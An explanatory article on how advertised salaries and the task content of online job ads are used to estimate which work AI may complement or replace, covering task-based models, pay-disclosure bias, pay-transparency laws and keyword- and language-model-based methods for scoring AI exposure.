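# Advertised pay, job tasks and AI: what salaries in job ads show about the work AI may complement or replace

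## Jobs, tasks, skills and advertised pay

Online job ads are now a standard source for studying what employers want and what they offer in return. An ad usually gives a title, a description of the work and a list of requirements, and it sometimes gives a salary. Economists compare the salaries of jobs with different duties to estimate what those duties are worth. More recently, they have used the same comparisons to try to infer which kinds of work artificial intelligence (AI) will make more valuable and which it will take over.

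Two invented ads are both headed "Accountant". A small-town practice wants someone to enter invoices and reconcile bank statements for $54,000 a year. A New York firm wants someone to advise clients on tax for $81,000. The second salary is 50% higher, but the ads don't show whether tax advice is worth 50% more than invoice entry, or whether AI will replace the people who enter invoices and help those who give advice.

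*The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 752.6 million ads from China's five leading recruitment platforms. In ads for accountants, bookkeeping and tax work made up 68% of the tasks mentioned when the pay was below ¥5,000 a month, but 49% when it was ¥30,000 to ¥50,000. Compliance, data analysis and administration made up a larger share of the tasks in the better-paid ads. Qualifications also differed with pay. At least one professional certificate was required in 28% of the lowest-paid ads, compared with 52% of those offering ¥12,000 to ¥20,000. The single salary an employer offers therefore covers both the work and the qualifications.

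### Occupations, tasks, skills and exposure

An **occupation** is a category statisticians use to group workers. In *Overview of BLS Statistics by Occupation*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics groups them by the work they do and by their skills, education, training and credentials, and gives "accountants and auditors" as an example. A **job** is the set of tasks and duties that one person performs, or is meant to perform, for an employer or in self-employment, according to the International Labour Organization definition used by Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training.

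Jobs within one occupation can pay very differently. In May 2024 the lowest-paid tenth of US accountants and auditors earned less than $52,780 and the highest-paid tenth more than $141,420, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors*. Both invented ads fall inside that range. An employer can title either ad "accountant", but official statisticians might still place the two jobs in different occupations, because entering transactions is a typical duty of bookkeeping clerks. The Bureau's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* puts the clerks' median pay at $50,670 in May 2025 and the accountants' at $83,680.

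A **task** is a unit of work that produces something, such as a reconciled account. A **skill** is a capability that a worker uses to do tasks. Stephany and Teutloff (2023), in *What is the Price of a Skill?*, describe tasks as features of jobs and skills as attributes of workers. For example, "prepare quarterly tax returns" is a task and "knowledge of tax law" is a skill. Job-ad datasets often blur the two because they reduce each ad to a list of keywords. Chen and colleagues built separate catalogues for this reason, one of 44,479 tasks and another of 20,721 requirements, which include licences, degrees and experience as well as skills. Without that separation, a researcher could easily credit a task with pay that the employer is offering for a licence.

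The **posted wage**, or advertised pay, is the pay an employer states in an ad, as one figure or a range. The official medians above instead describe what people in the occupation earn. A **wage gradient** is how much posted pay changes as the tasks in a job change, usually in percent and with some other features of the ad held constant. For example, if ads with ten percentage points more advisory work offered 3% more pay than other ads in the same city, that 3% would be a wage gradient.

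**AI exposure** is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or substantially speed up. If AI could do or substantially speed up four of an accountant's ten tasks, the job's exposure is 0.4. Research teams score tasks differently, but many start from O\*NET, the US government's database of the tasks and skills of each occupation. O\*NET has one national profile per occupation, so it cannot distinguish one accountant from another. Exposure does not show whether workers gain or lose. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), average exposure rises with pay, from 0.18 in the lowest-paid tenth of US occupations to 0.50 in the second-highest-paid tenth, then falls to 0.45 in the highest-paid tenth.

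Chen and colleagues scored accountants' tasks at about 0.49 for AI exposure on average. That average differed comparatively little between low-paid and high-paid ads, even though the duties differed a good deal, with less bookkeeping in the high-paid ads.

Exposure to AI is also different from demand for AI skills. An invoice clerk's job may be highly exposed even if the ad never mentions AI. A firm hiring someone to build machine-learning systems asks for AI skills, and any extra pay it offers for them is an **AI-skill premium**. Stephany and Teutloff estimated that AI skills, such as the programming and data analysis used to build AI systems, raised the wages of US-based workers on an online freelancing platform by 21% on average. This estimate does not directly apply to the pay of invoice clerks.

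### Work as a bundle of tasks

Economists define exposure through tasks, following an approach first developed to study computers. Earlier models assumed that technology made skilled or unskilled workers more productive at everything they did. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) instead asked which work tasks a computer can do. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understood the rules well enough to write them down, as with driving through city traffic or persuading a client.

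Their model has one equation for output, Q = (L<sub>R</sub> + C)<sup>1−β</sup> L<sub>N</sub><sup>β</sup>, where L<sub>R</sub> is routine labour, C is computer capital, L<sub>N</sub> is nonroutine labour and β is a number between 0 and 1. Computers and routine labour are added together, so one can replace the other. Nonroutine labour is a separate factor, and each hour of it produces more as that sum grows. Computers **substitute** for workers in a task if they do it in the workers' place, and **complement** them if they make the workers' own work on it more valuable. For instance, a comprehensive computer search of the legal literature improves a lawyer's research.

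Autor and colleagues tested the model on US data from 1960 to 1998. Routine work began to decline in the 1970s while nonroutine analytic and interactive work rose, and the shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. The model could account for 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that came from changes in tasks within occupations that kept the same name, which counting the workers in each occupation would miss.

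Daron Acemoglu and David Autor's broader 2011 version of the model has low-, middle- and high-skilled workers and a continuous range of tasks, with more skilled workers relatively better at more complex tasks (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025, *Tasks at work*). A new technology can make one group more productive or take over some of the tasks, and these two changes can affect wages differently. In later models, technology can also create new tasks. In all of these models, a firm gives each task to whichever worker or machine can do it at the lowest cost, so technology changes a job by changing who or what does its tasks.

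For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 6% fewer bookkeeping clerks in 2035 than in 2025, because software has automated many of their tasks. It also expects those who remain to spend less time entering data and more time analysing their clients' books.

The line between machine work and human work has moved a long way since 2003, when Autor and colleagues wrote that very few computer technologies could solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments. Large language models now do both. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) note in *AI and jobs* that these models learn implicit rules from data, which brings tasks that used to count as nonroutine within reach of automation. Tax advice is now a candidate for automation, along with invoice entry.

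*AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) describes a study in which Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and examined task records from 79 small and mid-sized firms. Accountants who used generative AI finished monthly statements 7.5 days sooner and shifted time from back-office processing towards clients. In mid-2025 they used it mainly for bookkeeping, and largely not for audit, tax strategy or valuation. Models have become much more capable since, so these findings show how accountants used AI early on and are a poor guide to what it could take on now.

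### The arithmetic behind the estimates

A **regression coefficient** is a slope. It gives the average difference in an outcome, such as pay, that goes with a one-unit difference in another variable when the rest of the variables in the regression stay the same. Acemoglu and colleagues compared 500 groups of US workers, defined by education, age, sex, race and whether they were born in the country, between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wage fell by 12% relative to other groups. The coefficient is therefore about −1.2, so a 5% loss of tasks goes with a relative wage fall of about 6% (−1.2 × 5 = −6).

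Studies of pay usually use the natural logarithm of the wage because gaps in logs can be added together. A **log point** is a gap of 0.01 in logs. Small gaps are nearly the same in log points as in percent, but large gaps are not. For example, the salaries in the two invented accountant ads differ by 50%, but the log gap is ln(81,000 / 54,000) = 0.405, or 40.5 log points.

**Fixed effects** restrict a comparison to ads that share something, such as the same employer. Suppose the New York firm also advertises an invoice-entry job, at $67,500. With a fixed effect for each firm, the premium for tax advice is 20% (81,000 / 67,500 = 1.2). The rest of the original 50% gap is the difference between what the New York firm and the small-town practice offer for the same work (67,500 / 54,000 = 1.25). In log points, the two parts add up to the total (18.2 + 22.3 = 40.5). The 20% is a fairer estimate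 of the premium for tax advice, but it is still imperfect, since the firm may require ten years' experience for the tax job and none for the other.

**Difference-in-differences** compares the change over time in one group with the change in another. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) follows two kinds of US clerk from 1980 to 2018. The average log hourly wage, after inflation, rose from 2.57 to 2.90 for accounting clerks and fell from 2.66 to 2.52 for inventory clerks. Accounting clerks' log wages therefore rose by 0.33 − (−0.14) = 0.47 relative to those of inventory clerks, a relative gain of about 60%. A researcher can treat such a difference as the effect of a technology only if the technology affected one group less and there is reason to think that the two groups' wages would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Neither condition holds here, because computers took over routine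 tasks in both occupations, so the 0.47 measures how differently wages changed under much the same shock.

### From a salary to a claim about AI

Drawing a conclusion about AI from the two accountant ads takes five steps, and a reader could accept the early steps but reject the later ones.

1. **The ad shows the tasks.** Employers write ads to attract applicants, and they have no need to list everything the new accountant will do. A researcher then has to turn the wording into tasks and keep them apart from requirements.

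2. **The salary shows the pay.** The figure in the ad is an offer, often a range, and many employers leave it out. In one large US collection, which *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) describes, 39.6% of ads had pay information in their text in May 2025. On the Chinese platforms 97.4% of ads carried a pay range. If the US employers who state pay differ from those who do not, the salaries that researchers can see are a skewed sample.

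3. **The wage gradient shows what the tasks are worth.** This is where the certificates matter. Accountants with more advisory work also tend to have more qualifications, and may work for richer firms in more expensive cities. Fixed effects can remove the firm and the city. They do much less about the person the employer hopes to hire.

4. **The gradient shows whether AI will complement or replace the people who do the tasks.** A gradient compares jobs under the technology that employers have at the time. Suppose tax advice pays well because few people can give it. An AI system that gives good tax advice would then threaten the premium, while one that only takes paperwork off the adviser's desk might raise it. The premium before AI arrives is the same in both cases.

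Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both had many tasks that computers could do, but their pay moved in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson argue that computers mostly took over accounting clerks' simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and left the problem-solving. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so pay rose by 39% while employment fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks mostly lost the tasks that needed expertise, and their pay fell by 13% while employment grew from 0.54 million to 1.48 million. The change in pay depended on which tasks were left. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerks' employment may instead have fallen because more productive clerks had met the demand for their work, but exposure alone would still be a bad predictor of pay.

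5. **Changes in the gradient show work being reallocated.** If the premium for advisory work grows after AI arrives, employers may be moving accountants towards advice. They may also be advertising fewer bookkeeping jobs and leaving the rest as they were. The first would be job redesign, a change in the tasks within the same kind of job, and the second reallocation, a change in which jobs employers advertise. The gradient could also move because different employers had started to state pay. And an ad is not a hire: an employer can advertise for a tax adviser, find nobody suitable at the posted salary, and leave the work where it was.

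## What an advertised salary measures

The New York firm advertises for a tax adviser at $81,000, but it may offer a strong candidate $85,000 and agree to $88,000 after bargaining. Advisers who joined five years ago may earn $95,000. Advertised pay can therefore differ from the pay an employer offers a particular person, the pay that person accepts, and the pay of people already in the job. Studies of job ads observe only advertised pay. Official wage statistics average over everyone in an occupation, from new hires to people with twenty years in the job.

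New hires tend to earn less than existing staff. Audoly, Bhuller and Reiremo (2024), in *The Pay and Non-Pay Content of Job Ads*, matched Norwegian ads to the workers employers then hired. The new hires were younger and lower-paid than the average worker at the same workplaces.

Advertised pay can also rise faster than actual pay. In January 2021 Colorado began requiring employers to state pay in their ads. Arnold, Quach and Taska (2025), in *The Impact of Pay Transparency in Job Postings on the Labor Market*, compared Colorado with other states before and after the law took effect. Among jobs whose ads stated pay in both periods, posted pay rose by 3.6% relative to other states. The earnings that workers reported on Glassdoor rose by only 1.3%. Some employers may have advertised a higher range and then paid near the bottom of it, and the Colorado law does not require employers to pay within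 the range they post.

### How many ads state pay

Batra, Michaud and Mongey (2023), in *Online Job Posts Contain Very Little Wage Information*, counted how often US employers stated pay in 141.8 million ads from 2012 to 2017. Burning Glass Technologies (now Lightcast) had gathered the ads from more than 45,000 job boards, company websites and other online sources. Only 14% of the ads had any pay information; about 6% gave a single figure and 8% gave a range.

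The ranges were wide, averaging 28% of their midpoint. A range of that width would run from about $70,000 to $92,000 around the New York firm's $81,000, and from about $58,000 to $77,000 around the $67,500 it offers for invoice entry. The two ranges overlap, so the 20% premium for tax advice, which compares midpoints, could be much larger or smaller for the people the firm actually hires.

The employers who stated pay were unrepresentative of the economy. Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, gave pay information in 1.2% of its 366,764 ads, while the US Department of Veterans Affairs gave it in 62.8% of its ads. The employers who stated pay most often were mainly government bodies, trucking firms, security contractors and health providers. A sample of accountants' posted salaries from those years would probably have included many from the public sector.

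### Posted pay against official pay

Batra and colleagues then compared the salaries in the ads with official averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. They ranked occupations by official pay and divided them into three groups, each with a third of US employment.

| Occupations | Ads with pay information | Average posted pay | Average official pay | Posted pay compared with official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
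| Lowest-paid third | 9.7% | $35,339 | $25,577 | 38% higher |
| Middle third | 17.1% | $47,693 | $43,346 | 10% higher |
| Highest-paid third | 11.6% | $86,632 | $96,705 | 10% lower |

All pay is in 2020 dollars, and pay ranges are counted at their midpoint. When occupations were divided more finely, into twenty groups, posted pay was about 40% above official pay in the lowest-paid occupations and about 20% below it in the highest-paid ones.

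New hires normally earn less than experienced colleagues, so posted pay should be below the official average. In low-wage occupations it was far above that average, which suggests that the employers who stated pay were the better-paying ones. In high-wage occupations, a shortfall of 10% or 20% might be the usual gap between new and experienced staff, so it is weaker evidence of selection.

The errors at the low and high ends of the pay scale both narrow the pay gap in the ads. Pay in the highest-paid third of occupations is 3.8 times that in the lowest-paid third in the official figures, but 2.5 times in the ads. Some of this difference may come from the mix of occupations within each third, since employers advertise some jobs online much more than others. Even so, a wage gradient estimated across occupations from these ads would probably be too flat. Batra and colleagues conclude that researchers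 should not use posted wages to study what either current or new employees earn.

Hazell and Taska (2025), in *Downward Rigidity in the Wage for New Hires*, are more optimistic about data from the same company. They kept only ads with a single pay figure, a job title and an identifiable workplace, for jobs that employers advertised in more than one quarter between 2010 and mid-2020. That left about 3 million ads, or 0.8% of US vacancies. They weighted the ads to match the national mix of occupations and compared average posted pay with new hires' pay in the Current Population Survey, a representative survey of US workers. Across states, new hires' pay differed by about 1.06% for each 1% difference in posted pay. The results were similar across industries and broad occupations.

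An ad might be a fair guide to starting pay for three reasons. First, many new hires accept the wage their employer sets. In a 2008 survey, between 30% and 65% did not bargain. Second, employers paid a median of $419 to place an ad on the four largest job boards in 2017, and this cost discourages them from posting out-of-date salaries. Third, the median ad stayed up for only 23 days.

The two papers mostly measure different things. Batra and colleagues compared the level of posted pay with the pay of all employees, while Hazell and Taska asked whether posted pay and new hires' pay move together. If ads in a low-wage occupation always overstated pay by 40%, posted and actual pay could still rise and fall together perfectly.

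The results don't fully agree, though. If posted pay were as compressed across occupations as the table suggests, Hazell and Taska should have found a coefficient nearer 1.5 than 1 when they compared occupations. Part of the difference is probably because they compared posted pay with the pay of new hires instead of all employees, and more of it may be because they excluded pay ranges. The relationship they found is also loose. Once they removed fixed differences between states, posted pay accounted for only about 3% of the remaining variation in survey pay. They attribute this low share to noise in the survey.

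Missing pay also causes problems for studies that follow employers over time. Batra and colleagues showed this with a placebo test. They labelled firms low-wage if their average posted pay in 2014 was under $15 an hour, then compared them with other firms around the start of 2015, when nothing relevant had happened. Pay at the low-wage firms appeared to rise anyway, and the false rise was three times as large among firms that seldom stated pay as among firms that often did. A firm with one or two stated salaries can look low-paying by chance, and the pay in its next few ads will tend to be closer to its true average. Researchers who sort employers by their posted pay before ChatGPT and then follow them could mistake the same drift for an effect of AI.

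### A worked example of disclosure selection

**Disclosure selection** is the bias that arises because job ads that state pay differ from those that don't. An invented labour market shows how much it can matter. Half of its low-value jobs pay $40,000 and the rest pay $60,000, while half of its high-value jobs pay $80,000 and the rest pay $120,000. The true averages are $50,000 and $100,000, so high-value jobs pay 100% more on average.

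Now suppose that employers offering $40,000 or $120,000 state pay a quarter as often as the others.

| Job | Pay | Ads placed | Ads stating pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-value | $40,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Low-value | $60,000 | 100 | 40 |
| High-value | $80,000 | 100 | 40 |
| High-value | $120,000 | 100 | 10 |

A researcher sees only the last column. The average for low-value jobs is (10 × 40,000 + 40 × 60,000) / 50 = $56,000. For high-value jobs it is (40 × 80,000 + 10 × 120,000) / 50 = $88,000. The gap therefore appears to be 57%, a little over half its true size.

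Then a law requires every employer to state pay in its job ads. Measured pay rises from $88,000 to $100,000 (14%) in high-value jobs and falls from $56,000 to $50,000 (11%) in low-value jobs, although no employer has changed a salary. If an AI system had arrived in the same year, a researcher could easily conclude that the system had made high-value work more valuable and low-value work less valuable.

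New York City's pay disclosure law took effect in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and California's and Washington's laws followed in January 2023.

The bias in the pay gap depends on how selection differs between the two kinds of job. If the $40,000 and $80,000 employers were the ones less likely to state pay, the observed averages would be $56,000 and $112,000, both too high, but the gap would still be 100%. Regression controls help when the likelihood of stating pay varies between employers or places. They help less when one employer states pay for some jobs but not others, which Arnold and colleagues found firms often doing in Colorado. The example also holds the mix of jobs fixed. In real data, a shift towards senior jobs would also raise average posted pay.

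### Why employers leave pay out

A field experiment suggests that low-paying employers have a motive to leave the wage out of their ads. *Wage information and applicant selection* (Balgova, Tekleselassie and colleagues, 2025), a Bank of England working paper, describes the experiment, which randomly added or withheld the wage on real vacancies. Stating the wage didn't change the average number of applications, but better-paid vacancies got more applicants and worse-paid ones got fewer. An employer offering $40,000 for work that others advertise at $60,000 would therefore lose applicants by stating the wage.

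The average quality of applicants did not change either, even though standard models predict that a high posted wage attracts better workers. Balgova and colleagues attribute this to employers and applicants both having limited information about how skilled an applicant is. They add that an employer who doesn't post a wage gains some insurance against an unproductive match. Presumably this is because the employer can learn more about a candidate before committing to a figure.

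Arnold and colleagues found that the highest-paying occupations remained the least likely to state pay even after Colorado's law, and they suggest that employers prefer to bargain over those salaries. Fear of losing applicants can't explain the omission, because an employer offering $120,000 should want applicants to know. Batra and colleagues found something similar among employers who did state pay. Within the same group of occupations, the better-paying firms were more likely to give a range, and their ranges were wider.

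Employers also have to consider their current staff when they advertise pay. An accountant on $75,000 who sees her firm advertising her own job at $81,000 may feel cheated or ask for a raise. The Minneapolis Fed's *Pay Transparency in Job Postings* lists lower morale among the drawbacks of disclosing pay. It adds that hiring managers may not know the market rate for a job, and may have to adjust existing salaries to match the ones they post.

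Employers who leave out a figure often give other information about pay. Audoly and colleagues classified the text of job ads in Norway, where employers have no general duty to state pay. About 60% of the ads mentioned pay, but only 30% gave a figure, a bracket or a reference to a collective agreement. The rest of that 60% used phrases such as "competitive conditions". Nearly all the ads mentioned something other than pay, such as flexible hours, permanent contracts or good colleagues. These features are also worth money to workers. In an earlier experiment that Audoly and colleagues cite, workers at a US call centre were willing to give up 8% of their salary to work from home. If advisory jobs allow home working and invoice jobs don't, the gap in salary understates the gap in what the jobs are worth to workers.

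Audoly and colleagues linked each of 110,913 Norwegian job ads to a single new hire, and found that the advertised features they could check in official registers generally matched the job. They also showed students pairs of real ads with no pay stated, and the students tended to prefer the employers that workers in the wider labour market favour. This is good evidence that ads are informative about jobs, but the study didn't test whether new hires received the posted salary.

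### Pay-transparency laws and disclosure in 2026

US employers now state pay much more often than they did when Batra and colleagues collected their data. Richard Audoly and Roshie Xing of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that an average of 15% of US ads included pay information before 2018, compared with about 53% since January 2024 (*Do Employers Comply with Pay Transparency Requirements in Job Postings?*, Liberty Street Economics, 2025). Only about 15% gave a single figure.

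Some of that rise came from major job boards, which began adding their own salary estimates to ads in 2018. Burning Glass did not mark which figures were estimates, and the share of ads with pay information doubled in a year. The number of ads in the data also grew by 520%, which Batra and colleagues attribute to duplicates: when two boards put different estimates on the same ad, the software counted it twice. They excluded data after 2017 for this reason. These figures are a job board's estimate of what similar jobs pay, not wages posted by employers, so a wage gradient that includes them will partly measure the board's formula.

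Laws account for much of the rest. By October 2025 ten US states and the District of Columbia required employers to state pay in ads. Massachusetts joined them that month with a law covering employers with at least 25 staff in the state, according to the ABA Journal's *State laws about pay transparency in job ads are gaining popularity*. Virginia followed in July 2026, and Delaware's law takes effect in September 2027, according to CXR's *Salary Transparency in Hiring* (2026).

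The laws vary in ways that affect the data. Colorado's law covers firms with even one employee in the state, while California's and Washington's exempt those with fewer than fifteen. Minnesota bans open-ended pay ranges, such as a starting salary with no upper limit. Since January 2026 California has required a good-faith estimate of what the employer expects to pay "upon hire", according to the company JDP. That brings the posted range closer to the pay a candidate is offered. It could also make pay in California appear to fall, if employers previously advertised the full range for the job, including what long-serving staff earn.

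Compliance with pay-transparency laws is patchy. In Colorado, the share of ads stating pay rose from about 35% before the law to about 50% just after it, and later to nearly 70%. Audoly and Xing estimated that about 24% of ads in the four earliest jurisdictions (Colorado, New York City, California and Washington) still did not comply in January 2025. Before the laws, the largest firms were the least likely to state pay, so the laws changed which employers' advertised pay researchers can see, as well as how many.

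The evidence is less clear on whether employers comply by posting vaguer figures. Batra and colleagues' preliminary analysis of Colorado found wider ranges after the law, while Arnold and colleagues, using other states as a comparison group, found no widening. Colorado's labour department does limit how vague a range can be. For example, an employer can't post the same $30,000 to $100,000 range for janitors and accountants unless it might really pay someone in either job as little as $30,000 or as much as $100,000.

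Disclosure still differs widely between countries. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, found explicit pay in 49% of US ads in June 2026, compared with 57% in Canada, 58% in the UK and 97% in Japan. The Chinese platforms that Chen and colleagues studied are close to Japan's level, so disclosure selection should be a much smaller problem there. Differences within a country matter too. In *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026), a study of US privacy jobs, the average salary was $146,467 among the ads that stated one. According to the study, this may overstate pay in the field because those ads come disproportionately from places that require disclosure, several of them expensive cities.

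A disclosure law can create a false link between pay and AI in job ads. Since January 2026, an Ontario law has required employers with at least 25 staff to state expected pay in their ads and to say whether they use AI in hiring. The share of Ontario ads that stated pay rose from 49% just before the law took effect to 71% by June 2026. Mentions of AI rose as well, and Indeed Hiring Lab found that the sectors with the largest increases in AI mentions also led the rise in pay disclosure.

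An employer that complies with the requirement to state pay is likely to comply with the requirement to disclose its use of AI in hiring. A Toronto firm that uses software to sort CVs might now advertise a bookkeeping job with a salary and a sentence about AI, when its 2025 ad had neither. The sentence describes how the firm recruits, not the bookkeeping work, but a keyword search could still record the ad as demand for AI skills. The ad would enter the sample of stated salaries at the same time. If the employers who comply pay more than those who don't, the data would show a pay premium for AI skills that no employer is offering.

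Employers in Ontario also don't have to state pay above $200,000 a year, and disclosure rose least in some of the highest-paying fields. It fell by one percentage point in ads for physicians and surgeons but rose by 46 points in civil engineering. A comparison of Ontario's posted pay in 2025 and 2026 would therefore cover two different mixes of occupations. Researchers could partly correct for this by following only jobs that stated pay in both years, as Arnold and colleagues did in Colorado, and by deleting the sentences about hiring before searching the ads for AI skills.

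## How tasks are read from the text of a job ad

Suppose the New York firm's ad reads: "Draft tax memos, meet clients to settle their tax plans, and handle routine correspondence. CPA licence and Excel required. Must be detail oriented." A reader can easily tell the duties from the requirements in one ad, but a researcher with 100 million ads needs software to do it. The choice of software affects which tasks are recorded.

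### Keywords sorted into groups

The simplest method is to search ads for particular words. In *Skill Requirements across Firms and Labor Markets*, Deming and Kahn (2018) used nearly 45 million US ads for professional jobs from 2010 to 2015. Burning Glass had already searched the ads for more than 10,000 standard words and phrases. Deming and Kahn sorted common ones into ten groups: cognitive, social, character, writing, customer service, project management, people management, financial, general computer and specialised software skills. An ad counts as asking for a skill if it contains at least one keyword from that group.

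The New York ad would probably count as asking for character skills ("detail oriented"), general computer skills (Excel) and customer service (clients). The customer service group covers the words customer, sales, client and patient, so ads for a tax adviser and a nurse can get the same label. The financial group covers budgeting, accounting, finance and cost, but not tax, so this ad might not count as financial. The groups are more reliable across many ads than for a single ad. Among ads for accountants and auditors, 84% asked for financial skills, compared with 16% of all professional ads.

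Deming and Kahn also found that, for most skills, the occupation accounted for only 2% to 8% of the variation between ads, and the employer for nearly 30%. Some employers may organise the same occupation differently, and others may just write longer ads. A fixed effect for each employer removes the differences in how work is organised along with the differences in ad length.

### Vendor taxonomies

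Many researchers use a data company's list of skills. The OECD (2021) sorted more than 17,000 skill keywords from Burning Glass into 61 categories. The company, now called Lightcast, lists over 34,000 skills. Its software scans an ad for sequences of words that indicate a skill and uses the surrounding text to settle ambiguous cases such as "AWS", which could mean Amazon Web Services or the American Welding Society. The software gives each match a confidence score and drops those below a threshold.

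Lightcast divides its list of skills into specialised skills, common skills and certifications. Lightcast's *What is a skill?* defines specialised skills as those needed mainly in a subset of occupations, or those that equip someone for a specific task. Common skills are those that many occupations use, such as communication and Microsoft Excel.

Lightcast's list of skills includes any attribute that an employer may use to describe a job's requirements, so not every entry is a task. In the version released on 23 October 2026, Lightcast merged "Nursing Home Care" into "Nursing Homes" and "Dementia Care" into "Dementia", replacing names for work with names for a place and an illness. This has little effect on a count of ads about dementia, but a researcher can learn less from the new names about what the person hired will do.

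The list also changes every four weeks. The October version merged more than 1,000 skills into others and put AI skills, which had been spread over several categories, into a single category with twelve subcategories. Two studies using different versions could therefore count different numbers of ads that mention AI skills.

Gallagher, Kerle and colleagues built a free software package that finds skill phrases in ads and maps them to Lightcast's list or to ESCO, the European Commission's classification of skills and occupations. For example, it can match both "team supervision" and "supervision of a team" to "supervise a team". Nesta's *Pipeline summary and metrics* reports that, across 58 occupations, the package found a median of 98% of the skills that ESCO lists as essential to each occupation. Each occupation had about 346 ads on average, so this result shows that the package can describe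 an occupation, but it is weak evidence that the package reads any single ad correctly.

### Language models that score each ad

A language model can work from whole sentences, so it can pick out duties that are not in a skills list. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) used two models in sequence on 9.4 million US ads, a 5% sample of those Lightcast collected between January 2021 and June 2025.

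In the first stage, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, extracted three to ten tasks from each ad. Wang and colleagues instructed it to include only work described in the ad, not other duties typical of the occupation, and to ignore pay, benefits and qualifications. It would therefore leave out the CPA licence in the New York ad. The model then matched each task to the closest group of Lightcast skills. Tasks matched to specialised skills got a weight of 2 and those matched to common skills a weight of 1, so that work specific to the job counted for more.

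In the second stage, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, gave each task one of three labels based on whether generative AI could cut the time the task takes by at least half at equivalent quality. Quality is equivalent if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. The test is adapted from a rubric that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024.

- **E1, direct exposure:** a single off-the-shelf AI tool could halve the time. Drafting emails and summarising documents are typical examples.
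- **E2, indirect exposure:** such a tool could halve the time only with some extra software built around it, for instance to search a firm's private files.
- **E0, no exposure:** neither would be enough. Work that needs substantial personal contact, or a decision that only a licensed person can make, belongs here.

An ad's exposure is the weighted share of its tasks labelled E1 plus half the weighted share labelled E2. The New York ad might score as follows.

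| Task | Skill type | Weight | Label | Exposed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft tax memos | Specialised | 2 | E1 | 2 |
| Meet clients to settle their tax plans | Specialised | 2 | E0 | 0 |
| Handle routine correspondence | Common | 1 | E1 | 1 |
| Total | | 5 | | 3 |

The score is 3/5 = 0.6. With equal weights it would be 2/3, or 0.67. If the model classified drafting memos as needing access to the client's files, that task would become E2 and count for half, and the score would fall to (1 + 0 + 1)/5 = 0.4.

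Across the whole sample, the average ad scored 0.40, but it would have scored 0.28 if E2 tasks counted for nothing and 0.51 if they counted in full. The line between E1 and E2 is also moving, because AI agents can now open files and use ordinary office software themselves. For this reason, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) rewrote the rubric in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* to count a task as directly exposed if an agent with standard browser and workspace tools could halve the time it takes. Under their version, the tax memo might well be E1 again.

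Wang and colleagues publish two scored ads, one for a technical consultant (0.87) and one for a retail sales associate (0.07). The only exposed task in the retail ad was monitoring inventory, which was labelled E2. The weights they list for that ad's seven tasks give a score of 0.09 rather than 0.07. The error is small, but it shows how much a single ad's score can depend on one label and one weight.

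Because the method scores each ad separately, it can find differences within an occupation that O\*NET's single profile misses. Wang and colleagues use it to separate changes in which jobs employers advertise from changes in the work within those jobs. To check their scores, they averaged them by occupation and found a high correlation with scores based on Eloundou's method. This supports the ranking of occupations, though the two sets of scores share much of the same rubric. It doesn't show whether the differences within occupations are right.

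### One score per task, reused across ads

Running a model on every ad is expensive, so Wang and colleagues took a sample. Chen and colleagues used language models to build a catalogue of tasks, then used ordinary text search to find those tasks in all 752.6 million of their Chinese ads.

First, a model extracted short phrases from a sample of 2.31 million job descriptions. Software grouped phrases with similar meanings, and a model judged whether about 520,000 doubtful pairs described the same task, for about ¥3,300 in total. It had to distinguish, for example, "equipment maintenance" from "client maintenance". The entry for maintaining client relationships covered 797 wordings. Five models then wrote search patterns for every entry, and Chen and colleagues kept the patterns that worked best for each. A single workstation could search all the ads in a few hours.

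A model also scored each task once for AI exposure, from 0 to 1. Greeting walk-in customers got 0.20 and conducting data analysis got 0.75. Every ad that mentions a task gets the same score for it, whereas in Wang and colleagues' method, drafting tax memos could be E1 in one ad and E2 in another. The Chinese catalogue's fixed scores make comparisons between years more consistent but ignore differences in context. Its score also has no 50% threshold and combines work that AI speeds up with work that AI takes over, so the 0.49 average for Chinese accountants is on a different scale from the 0.6 for the New York ad.

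Chen and colleagues tested the search patterns on descriptions they had held back. For the median task, the patterns' count differed from the language model's by a factor of about 1.5, and about 7% of ads matched no task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these checks, which compare one machine's reading with another's, show that the method is reproducible but not that it agrees with human judgement.

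Models can also make serious mistakes when assigning ads to occupations, which researchers must do to use occupation fixed effects. When Chen and colleagues asked six leading models for official occupation codes from memory, the models invented or mismatched the codes for 80% to 100% of job titles. The team instead had a model match each recruitment platform's own job categories to official codes once, then applied each match to every ad in that category.

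### Whether ads describe the work

All of these methods assume that an ad describes what the person hired will do. Daly, Groes and Jensen (2025), in *Skill demand versus skill use*, tested this for white-collar jobs at private firms in Denmark between 2007 and 2017. The Danish Labour Force Survey asks people to describe their main tasks in their own words, and official registers show who employs them. Daly and colleagues linked 2,750 recent hires to ads their employer had placed for the same occupation in the month they started or the four months before. They sorted the words in the ads and the survey answers into nine skill types, close to Deming and Kahn's ten.

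The ads mentioned six of the nine skill types on average. Among workers whose answers fitted any of these types, 72% named only one. For 10.3% of workers, the ad did not mention the skill they mainly used.

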